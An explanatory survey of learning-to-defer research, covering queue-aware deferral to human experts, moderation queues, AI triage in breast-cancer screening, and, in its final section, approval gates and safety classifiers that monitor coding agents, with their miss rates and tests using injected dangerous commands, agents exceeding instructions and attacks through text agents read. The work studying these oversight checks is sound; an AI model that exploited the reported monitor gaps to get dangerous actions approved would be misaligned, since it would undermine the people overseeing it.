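When a wrapper withholds a doubtful program, a person has to take it over, and that person may already have others waiting. Most of the methods so far apply the same penalty for a review however busy the reviewers are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) let the penalty rise as the queue grows. For each question, their algorithm, KL-PBD, either sends out a language model's answer or puts the question in a queue for human experts. It uses the experts' answers to learn how far to trust the model.

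### Comparing the model with the expert

KL-PBD belongs to the work on learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) began in *Predict Responsibly*. Earlier methods, such as Chow's rule, charge a fixed penalty for every case the model passes on. Madras and colleagues replaced the penalty with the expert's own loss on that case. If every mistake counts as 1, the loss of the whole system is

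P(the model answers and is wrong) + P(the system defers and the expert is wrong).

Each case adds to only one of these terms, so the total is lowest when every case goes to whichever of the model and the expert is less likely to get it wrong. According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the best rule is to defer a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right about it as the model's best answer is. A confidence threshold instead compares the model's confidence with a fixed number. Madras and colleagues showed that the two rules are the same if the expert is equally reliable on every case.

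Their example is skin cancer. Suppose a model is right about 70% of suspected non-pigmented melanomas and a doctor about 60%, while on ordinary moles the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 97%. A confidence threshold of 80% sends the non-pigmented cases to the doctor and leaves the moles to the model, so each case goes to whichever is less accurate on it. With equal numbers of each, the system is right 75% of the time. Comparing the model and doctor on each case and choosing the more accurate one raises this to 83.5%.

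Developers can't train a network directly on a count of mistakes, because a small change to the network usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a different loss, which treats "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training case, the loss is −log of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. If the expert was right, the loss also adds −log of the probability the network gives to "defer". They prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that the model that minimises it, out of all possible models, makes the same choices as the best rule.

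Training the model and the deferral rule together also lets a small model specialise. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and will probably fail to separate the cases in either, whereas one trained with the deferral rule learns the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that such a model does badly on the cases it usually passes on, and must answer them when no expert is free. With a queue that fills up, this could happen every day. KL-PBD leaves the language model as it is and learns only when to defer.

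*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different problem, caused by having several experts. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right and each expert has an 80% chance. With one expert, the 2020 loss turns these into scores of 0.50 for the model and 0.44 for the expert. With five, the scores are 0.18 for the model and 0.16 for each expert. The order is still correct, but the scores are no longer chances of being right, which a rule that weighs mistakes against waiting time depends on. Montreuil and colleagues instead give each expert a separate output. On a set of clothing images, this did better than the older loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

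### The price of joining the queue

In the KL-PBD model, at most one question arrives per round. The language model produces an answer and a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or defers the question. The experts are always right, but they work at a limited speed, and the queue has a maximum length. There are three costs:

- c_e for each wrong answer that goes out
- c_exp for each question the system defers
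- c_hold for each question waiting, in every round.

If h is the model's accuracy at the given confidence level and b is the number of questions waiting, the best policy defers when

c_e × (1 − h) > M(b).

The left side is the expected cost of accepting the model's answer. M(b) is the marginal cost of deferral, which is the expert's fee plus the increase in later costs from adding one more question to the queue. M(b) also depends on how many rounds are left.

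Suppose the customer-service company runs a technical help desk that receives one question each minute. A wrong answer costs £10, an expert's answer costs £2.50, and each minute of waiting costs 30p. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in any given minute. These settings come from the main experiments of Saketos and colleagues, with their unit of cost set to £10. The model answers about 60% of these questions correctly, so letting it answer costs an average of £4 per question.

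If the queue is empty when the last question of the day arrives, there is a 65% chance that the experts don't finish it in the first minute. In that case, it waits another 2.9 minutes on average, which costs 86p. The marginal cost is £2.50 + 0.65 × £0.86, or £3.06, so the company should defer. Each question already waiting adds another 86p.

| Questions already waiting | Marginal cost, last question of the day | Marginal cost, well before the end |
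|---|---|---|
| 0 | £3.06 | £3.67 |
| 1 | £3.91 | £4.86 |
| 2 | £4.77 | £5.71 |
| 4 | £6.49 | £7.43 |

With two questions waiting, deferring costs more than £4, so the model should answer the same question it would have sent to an expert if the queue were empty. If the model were right only 30% of the time on this question, its answer would cost £7, and it should send the question to the experts even with four others ahead.

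The last column is higher because a question deferred earlier can take the experts' time from a later one. If all the questions are alike, the company saves 94p (£4 minus £3.06) whenever it defers one to idle experts. Lengthening the queue removes one of those chances, so while more questions are to come, the company should defer only when nobody is waiting. A fixed confidence threshold can't implement this rule because the right threshold changes with the length of the queue.

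### The learning trap

So far we have assumed that the company knows the model's accuracy at each confidence level. In practice it has to learn this from the experts, who see only deferred questions. This is the selective labels problem, made harder because the labels arrive only after the queue has moved.

Suppose the company should defer when accuracy is below 63%, and at one confidence level the model is right half the time. A company that acts on the average so far defers the first question at that level. Half the time, the model's answer is right, and the estimate becomes 100%. The company then accepts every later answer at that level, so it collects no more labels and never corrects the estimate. As in the greedy tax audits that neglected the florists, an estimate that is too low does get corrected, because the company keeps deferring questions and collecting labels.

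KL-PBD avoids the trap by acting on a lower confidence bound, the lowest accuracy that the labels still make plausible. For each confidence level, this is the smallest q for which

n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T.

Here n is the number of the model's answers that experts have checked at that level, ĥ is the share of those answers that were right, and T is the total number of questions expected. The function kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ log(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) log((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q)) measures how badly an accuracy of q fits the observed share.

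For 100,000 questions, the right side is about 14. After one checked answer, the bound is practically zero even if that answer was correct, so the company keeps deferring when the queue allows. Even if every checked answer is correct, the bound doesn't rise above 63% until 31 have been checked. The low estimates also make future questions look riskier, which raises the marginal cost of deferral, so KL-PBD sometimes accepts an answer that it should have deferred.

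Saketos and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the expected extra cost compared with the best policy for someone who knew every accuracy from the start. With K confidence levels, they prove two limits:

- Regret is at most of order K log T / γ, where γ is the smallest nonzero gap between an accuracy and a threshold the best policy uses. If γ stays fixed, each doubling of the number of questions adds only about the same amount of regret.
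- Whatever the gaps, regret is at most of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many questions then at most double the regret, so the extra cost per question halves.

They also prove that no algorithm can improve much on these rates in general.

The guarantees assume that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. Once the lower bound for a level passes the threshold for an empty queue, KL-PBD stops checking that level, even when the experts are idle. A model update that halved accuracy at that level would then go unnoticed. A company using KL-PBD would still need a minimum rate of random checks, or would need to restart the learning after each update.

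### Results on three sets of questions

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K (school maths), NuminaMath (competition maths) and MedMCQA (medical exams). Three small Qwen models each answered every question 20 times. A model's most common answer counted as its final answer, and the share of the 20 that matched it was the confidence level. No people took part. The researchers used answer keys in place of expert responses and simulated the queue using artificial service times.

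The table shows average regret over 100,000 questions with Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three models. A regret of 100 is as bad as 100 extra wrong answers.

| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, with a less cautious bound | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Same rule, using the average so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Same rule, taking confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
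| Learns accuracy but ignores the queue until it is full | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On MedMCQA, agreement among the 20 answers was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 agreed, the model was right 79% of the time, and below that level accuracy barely varied with agreement. Taking agreement at face value as a measure of confidence therefore led to high regret. On NuminaMath, agreement was more informative, and trusting it led to less regret than KL-PBD incurred by learning. Even after 200,000 questions, KL-PBD's regret was 545, compared with 465 for trusting agreement. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but the proofs cover the more cautious KL-PBD.

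The learning trap shows up in individual runs. With the smallest model on NuminaMath, the rule that used the average so far had a regret of 11 in its best run and 10,658 in its worst. The runs that deferred least generally had the highest regret.

Ignoring the queue is harmless if the experts finish every question within the round. When they had a 20% chance of finishing a question in a round, the methods that ignored the queue kept it full between 41% and 56% of the time on MedMCQA, and had over 200 times the regret of KL-PBD+. Outcomes would probably vary more with real experts, because they make mistakes and may take longer on questions that are hard for the model.

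### Posts waiting for a moderator

Content moderation has a similar queue on a much larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. In their model, an AI system immediately keeps or removes each post and decides whether to also send it for review. A harmful post that stays up does harm for as long as people view it, so a late review is worth less.

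Platforms commonly send posts for review when their estimated harm is near the borderline, which Lykouris and Weng point out can waste reviews. Suppose half the posts of one type do 0.1 units of harm an hour and half do 0.1 units of good. Their average harm is zero, right on the borderline, but the expected loss without review is only 0.05 units an hour per post. In another type, 10% of posts do 20 units of harm an hour and 90% do 1 unit of good. Removing them all is better than keeping them all, but it still loses an average of 0.9 units of good an hour per post, so reviewing a post of this type is worth 18 times as much.

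Their rule therefore sends a post for review when its expected loss over its lifetime, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. As the queue grows, a post needs a higher expected loss to join it. In simulations, the rule did much better than policies that ignored congestion, including one that adjusted to changes in the number of reviewers.

In this setting, adjusting estimates for uncertainty is not enough to escape the learning trap. A label can correct the AI system's decisions on later posts of the same type, but a rule that values a review only by its effect on the current post omits that benefit. Lykouris and Weng simulated 100,000 periods with two types of post, and 95% of posts of the second type were harmful. One algorithm estimated the value of a review generously when a post was uncertain, much as KL-PBD does. But reviewers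 always served the longer queue, which held the first type, so they never reviewed a post of the second type. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by adding a priority slot that held one post at a time from types the system could not yet classify reliably. All of these results assume that reviewers are always right.

### Assigning cases to different experts

If some experts are better than others, the best rule for a single case sends too much work to the best one. Alves and colleagues instead assign a whole batch at once, within a limit for each person. Suppose two analysts can each take one more case:

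| | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

If the cases are assigned in order, Ana gets the first and Ben gets the second, and their average accuracy is 77.5%. Swapping the two cases raises the average to 90%. With hundreds of cases, a solver searches for the best assignment. The method, called DeCCaF, uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right on a given case. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what most companies have.

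Alves and colleagues tested the assignment method DeCCaF on fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts and an AI classifier, each limited to about a tenth of the alerts. In one of six scenarios, mistakes per 100 alerts cost as much as 4.0 missed frauds under random assignment, 3.6 when each alert went to the best analyst still free, and 3.4 under DeCCaF. They report that DeCCaF reduced costs by 8.4% on average. In the scenario where false alarms cost least and fraud was most common among the alerts, DeCCaF did not clearly beat random assignment.

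Such a system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy then falls. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows fair comparisons and provides fresh training data.

New staff have no record from which a model can learn when to send them questions. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trains one model on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a few labelled examples. With a modest number of labels per expert, it came close to a system trained on every expert's full record. The ten experts were also simulated, and each was perfect on about 80% of the categories and always wrong on the rest. Real expertise is less clear-cut and would presumably take more examples to learn.

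### Experts whose accuracy changes

Experts' accuracy also varies over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. The best rule keeps the same form but uses the expert's chance of being right at that moment. If the model is 80% likely to be right about a case and the expert's accuracy on such cases falls from 85% to 75%, the model should take over.

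Mou and colleagues tried two ways of learning this. One fits a separate deferral rule for each position in the working session, and the other uses a recurrent network that reads the expert's recent results. Both did about equally well, and both beat ordinary learning to defer in three tests:

- On everyday photographs, with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, the recurrent version raised system accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points.
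- On chest X-rays, it raised the average probability of ranking an image with a finding above one without from 0.79 to 0.84. The expert was simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the drift to separate the methods.
- On hate speech, with invented patterns of fatigue and practice, it raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

They also replayed the three annotators' actual answers to the photographs, and the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. Each person gave only 200 answers, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. The replay is the best evidence here that the method works with real people, though the annotators were labelling simple pictures and had no queue to clear.

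Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points on the photographs, although feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. A company might therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable, without tracking each person's mistakes through the day. That would also avoid the risk, raised by Mou and colleagues, that employers could use such records to monitor their staff.

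The learning trap also occurs here, with the roles reversed. The system gets the expert's answers only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it has no data to show when that expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check for recovery. While the expert is performing poorly, these may be the only cases a person sees.

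## Breast-cancer screening with AI triage

Breast screening provides evidence of how practising radiologists behave when a model passes them cases, including from a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Studies of deferral usually simulate the experts instead. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Few women screened have cancer and radiologists are in short supply, so an obvious way to save their time is to drop the second reading where it is least likely to help.

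### One reader or two

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI triage at four sites in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If the software failed to give a score, the examination went to standard double reading.

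Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. The software flagged about the top 1% as extra high risk. Under the protocol, radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported an interim safety check on the first 80,000 women. These are the figures for the half who had AI:

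| Risk score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

An older analysis that Lång and colleagues cite suggests that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly one more for every ten that a single reader finds. If that ratio held at every score, second readings would find about one extra cancer per 10,000 examinations scored 1 to 9, and about one per 150 examinations scored 10.

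Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, gave the results for everyone:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the reduction saved about 970 hours.

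Triage alone can't explain the extra cancers detected, because no examination in the AI group was meant to get more readings than it would have had under standard care. The extra detections probably came from the AI's marks and from radiologists knowing the scores. The trial tested triage, marks and visible scores together, so it doesn't show what would happen if a programme used the score only to drop second readings.

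### Cancers found between screenings

A cancer missed at one screening may be found before the next, as an interval cancer. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis, and their rate was the trial's main outcome. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, or about 82 and 93 cancers respectively.

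The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI than without it. The ratio of the interval-cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI narrowly met the standard. The interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

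Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists don't recall, was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity calls for caution because the calculation counts only diagnosed cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% even if interval cancers had not fallen.

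Since the groups were random, they should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 or so must be cancers that were still undiagnosed in the standard group. Some would presumably have appeared at the next screening, and finding them early is a benefit. Others might never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the extra in situ cancers was of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless.

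### CoDoC: learning from past decisions

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, would instead let the AI decide many cases alone. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described CoDoC, and a journal publication followed in 2023. CoDoC is a simple form of learning to defer that uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score and leaves the AI unchanged.

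Training CoDoC requires past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. From these, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where doing so improves a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose 4% of cancers and 3% of healthy women have scores just below the AI's threshold for recall, so the AI would clear them all. If clinicians would catch half of these cancers and recall a tenth of these healthy women, deferring to them raises sensitivity by 2 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.3 points. With sensitivity and specificity weighted equally, CoDoC defers. In a band of very low scores with 1% of the cancers and 60% of the healthy women, deferring at the same catch and recall rates would raise sensitivity by 0.5 points and lower specificity by 6 points, so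 CoDoC lets the AI clear them.

Cancers are rare, so counts at individual scores are noisy. CoDoC smooths them before comparing the AI with the clinicians. The smoothing made little difference with large training sets but helped with small ones.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women screened between 2012 and 2015, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. They replayed the original radiologists' decisions whenever CoDoC deferred to double reading:

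| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

They report 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians. The specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by closer to 20%, which is still substantial. About two-thirds of the women would have had no human reader.

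On 7,074 American examinations, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and kept sensitivity at 96.7%, with 53% fewer readings than if a single radiologist had read everything. The sensitivity figure is based on only about 30 cancers, of which CoDoC missed one.

The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the systems but didn't help with the two best, which may be the most useful result for anyone considering deferral. To find out why it didn't help, the researchers trained a much more flexible rule on the test cases themselves. Even with that unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on the AI alone. A company can run the same check on its own records before paying for reviewers, since no rule based on the score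 will help in use if none helps in hindsight.

### What clinics have tested since

Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC's medical settings as "hypothetical", and no prospective trial of it seems to have appeared since. Clinics have tested other ways of using AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. The AI-alone result is the closest anyone has come to testing CoDoC's central idea, but it is not very close. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, people at a consensus conference still reviewed the examinations that the AI flagged.

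The PRAIM study followed 463,094 women in ordinary screening in Germany. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and that almost the same share of women were recalled in both groups. PRAIM was not randomised, so differences between the women or their radiologists may explain part of the gap in detection.

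England began a larger trial in November 2026 that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### What to tell the person who gets the case

When CoDoC deferred a British mammogram, the researchers looked up what radiologists had decided years earlier, without knowing that an AI would defer the case. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied whether people's accuracy changes when they know that an AI has deferred a case to them.

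Their participants looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each participant judged 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions:

- no information about the model
- a message that the model had deferred
- the model's prediction
- both.

Telling participants about the deferral without showing them the prediction significantly improved their accuracy. Bondi and colleagues suggest that sharing a model's predictions may do harm when images are ambiguous, and that people can pay more attention to a task when they know it requires more.

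The design probably made the predictions look especially bad. The researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, no better than a coin toss. But participants had just practised on ten examples, and the model was right on nine of those, so they had good reason to trust it too much. A real system has a milder version of this problem, because people form their opinion of a model from its usual performance and then receive the cases on which it is worst.

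Other evidence suggests caution about showing predictions. Bondi and colleagues cite an experiment in which incorrect advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. A 2024 review found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

The customer-service company could therefore have its reviewers record their own judgment first, as ballot readers should, but tell them when the system was unsure. Labeling these deferred replies would weaken the random floor, however. Reviewers could tell that unlabeled replies were random picks and probably fine, and might check them less carefully. The company would then underestimate what its triage score misses. To avoid this, it may have to drop the label and accept some loss of accuracy on deferred replies.

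### Reading for cancers that are almost never there

By design, MASAI's radiologists knew which examinations were low risk. Lång and colleagues expected that knowing the risk would help radiologists recall fewer healthy women when cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers when it was likely.

Radiologists used their own judgment even in the extra-high-risk group, recalling only 39% of the women despite the instruction to recall them. In the interim analysis, 136 of the 189 women recalled from this group had cancer. Because false positives hadn't increased, Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks caused no harmful automation bias.

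But false positives reveal only one kind of automation bias, accepting a false alarm. A radiologist can also trust a low score that is wrong and miss a cancer. Someone who reads 50 low-scoring examinations an hour finds one cancer in about 100 hours, so their attention probably slips sometimes. The screening results can't show whether the six cancers found among 30,464 low-scoring examinations were nearly all there were or only half.

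Interval cancers provide a check, and it is reassuring that their overall number did not rise, but extra cancers found at high risk scores could offset extra misses at low ones. Comparing interval cancers by risk score would help separate the two effects. Radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the standard group. This is a small warning sign, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

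Radiologists may also come to rely more on the AI. Detection was 20% higher with AI in the interim analysis and 29% higher at the end, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists' increasing trust may partly explain the change. That trust would be harmful if a later version of the software began to miss cancers that the current version detects.

### Whether a second opinion would change anything

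MASAI assigned second readers to the exams with the highest AI scores. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proposes choosing cases by how much a person's opinion is likely to improve the decision. A review has no immediate value if the decision would be the same whatever the reader said, even if the reader has a lot of information that the model lacks.

Their measure, boundary regret, is the expected reward of the best decision minus that of the model's original decision, both calculated after the reader gives an opinion. The value of asking the reader is the average of this difference over all the opinions the reader might give.

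Suppose a model puts the chance of disease at 30%, and a radiologist detects 80% of disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. If the radiologist reports disease, the chance rises to 77%. If not, it falls to 9%. Whether this matters depends on the rewards for correct decisions, which set the chance of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile:

| Reward for treating disease | Reward for clearing a healthy patient | Treat above | Model's decision | Opinion that changes it | Value of asking |
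|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Clear | "Disease" | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 17% | Treat | "Healthy" | 0.33 |
| 1 | 5 | 83% | Clear | None | 0 |

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions. For each radiologist, the majority view of the other four served as the truth. Each selection rule could send between 5% and 50% of the cases to the radiologist. The table gives the average gain in reward per 100 X-rays, compared with no review, for the smallest and largest budgets:

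| Treat above | Budget | Boundary regret | Distance to threshold | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 20.2 |
| 17% | 5% | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 17% | 50% | 41.1 | 41.6 | 29.6 | 26.6 |
| 83% | 5% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 83% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

"Uncertainty" means choosing the cases where the model's probability is closest to 50%, and "distance to threshold" means choosing those where it is closest to the threshold at which the decision changes. With a threshold of 50%, the two rules are identical, and boundary regret beat them at every budget. With a threshold of 17%, boundary regret still clearly beat uncertainty but did little or no better than distance to threshold. With a threshold of 83%, hardly any opinion could change a decision, so no rule gained much. Even among the cases where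 radiologist and model disagreed most, 97% had an estimated boundary regret of zero.

The size of the gains is somewhat suspect. With equal rewards, reviewing a random half of the X-rays produced 20 more correct decisions per 100 X-rays, or 40 per 100 reviewed, so the model alone must have been wrong at least 40% of the time. Shah and colleagues fitted a new formula to combine the model's probability with the radiologist's opinion, and used it only on reviewed cases. Some of the gain may come from this formula correcting the model's bias rather than from the radiologist.

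Using the wrong rewards reduced the gains at every budget. The researchers tested this by ranking cases as if both mistakes were equally bad, although missing disease was really five times as bad. At budgets up to 20%, this ranking and the correct one selected none of the same X-rays. A company therefore needs to know how much worse one mistake is than another before it can know which cases its reviewers should see.

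In breast screening, missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, so the 17% threshold is the nearest comparison. At that threshold, a simple rule that sends human reviewers the cases closest to it did almost as well as boundary regret. MASAI's rule may be close to this in practice. Radiologists found cancer in only 28% of the extra-high-risk group, so even in the highest-risk cases a reader could reasonably decide for or against recall.

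### Why screening is a favourable case

Much of what makes triage hard elsewhere is less of a problem in breast-cancer screening. Symptoms or the next screening usually reveal a cancer that was missed, and a cancer registry records it, whatever score the AI gave. Selective labels are therefore a much smaller problem than for the customer-service company, whose customers may never discover that a reply was wrong. The main gap in the data is that once doctors have treated a small cancer, nobody can find out whether it would ever have caused harm.

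Neither the women nor the clinics gain from a falsely low score, and tumours don't change their appearance to score below 10. Past mammograms are therefore a fair guide to future ones, as long as the equipment, the software and the women screened stay much the same. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved a diagnostic AI from Britain to a new American population, its accuracy fell, but CoDoC, once trained on local cases, still improved on both the AI and the radiologists.

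MASAI's interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022. By then there was a newer version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%, so the update mostly improved the scores of cancers that radiologists were already finding.

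Such comparisons take much less time than a new trial, and the MASAI researchers plan to store their mammograms to test later versions against known outcomes. A company could keep a similar archive of outputs whose faults it has since discovered. Replaying old cases shows how a new version would score them, but not how people would read them after seeing the new scores.

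## Approval requests from coding agents

A coding agent runs commands, edits files and deploys software. Some of these actions, such as deleting a database, are hard to undo, but the people who approve them are usually busy with other work, unlike radiologists, who read mammograms as their main job. Developers therefore let the agent carry out routine actions alone and make it wait for a person's approval before taking riskier ones.

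OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit its own project and run local commands. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it must ask before editing files elsewhere, using a blocked network connection or running a command that needs wider permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval.

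### What people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since they should approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

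Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study that compared people with its own classifier, an AI model that judges each action. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the classifier, and the testers had little to lose by approving because the project was artificial. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

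As a second check, the testers would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they rejected six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

### Classifiers in place of people

From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in its classifier mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Low-risk actions such as reading a file skip the classifier. For other actions, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

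The developers have published these error rates:

| Classifier | Tested on | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage only | Real actions | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Anthropic, both stages | Real actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Anthropic, both stages | Synthetic attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | – | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic attacks through text the agent reads | – | 0.7% |

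Anthropic's second stage cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code's system missed 81% of dangerous actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

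In OpenAI's snapshot, the AI reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three, so a person had to make three decisions instead of 720.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asked how many actions such a system should escalate if the person reviewing them gets tired. Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and gave each decision a cost:

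| Turan's label | Actions | Cost if allowed | Cost if escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

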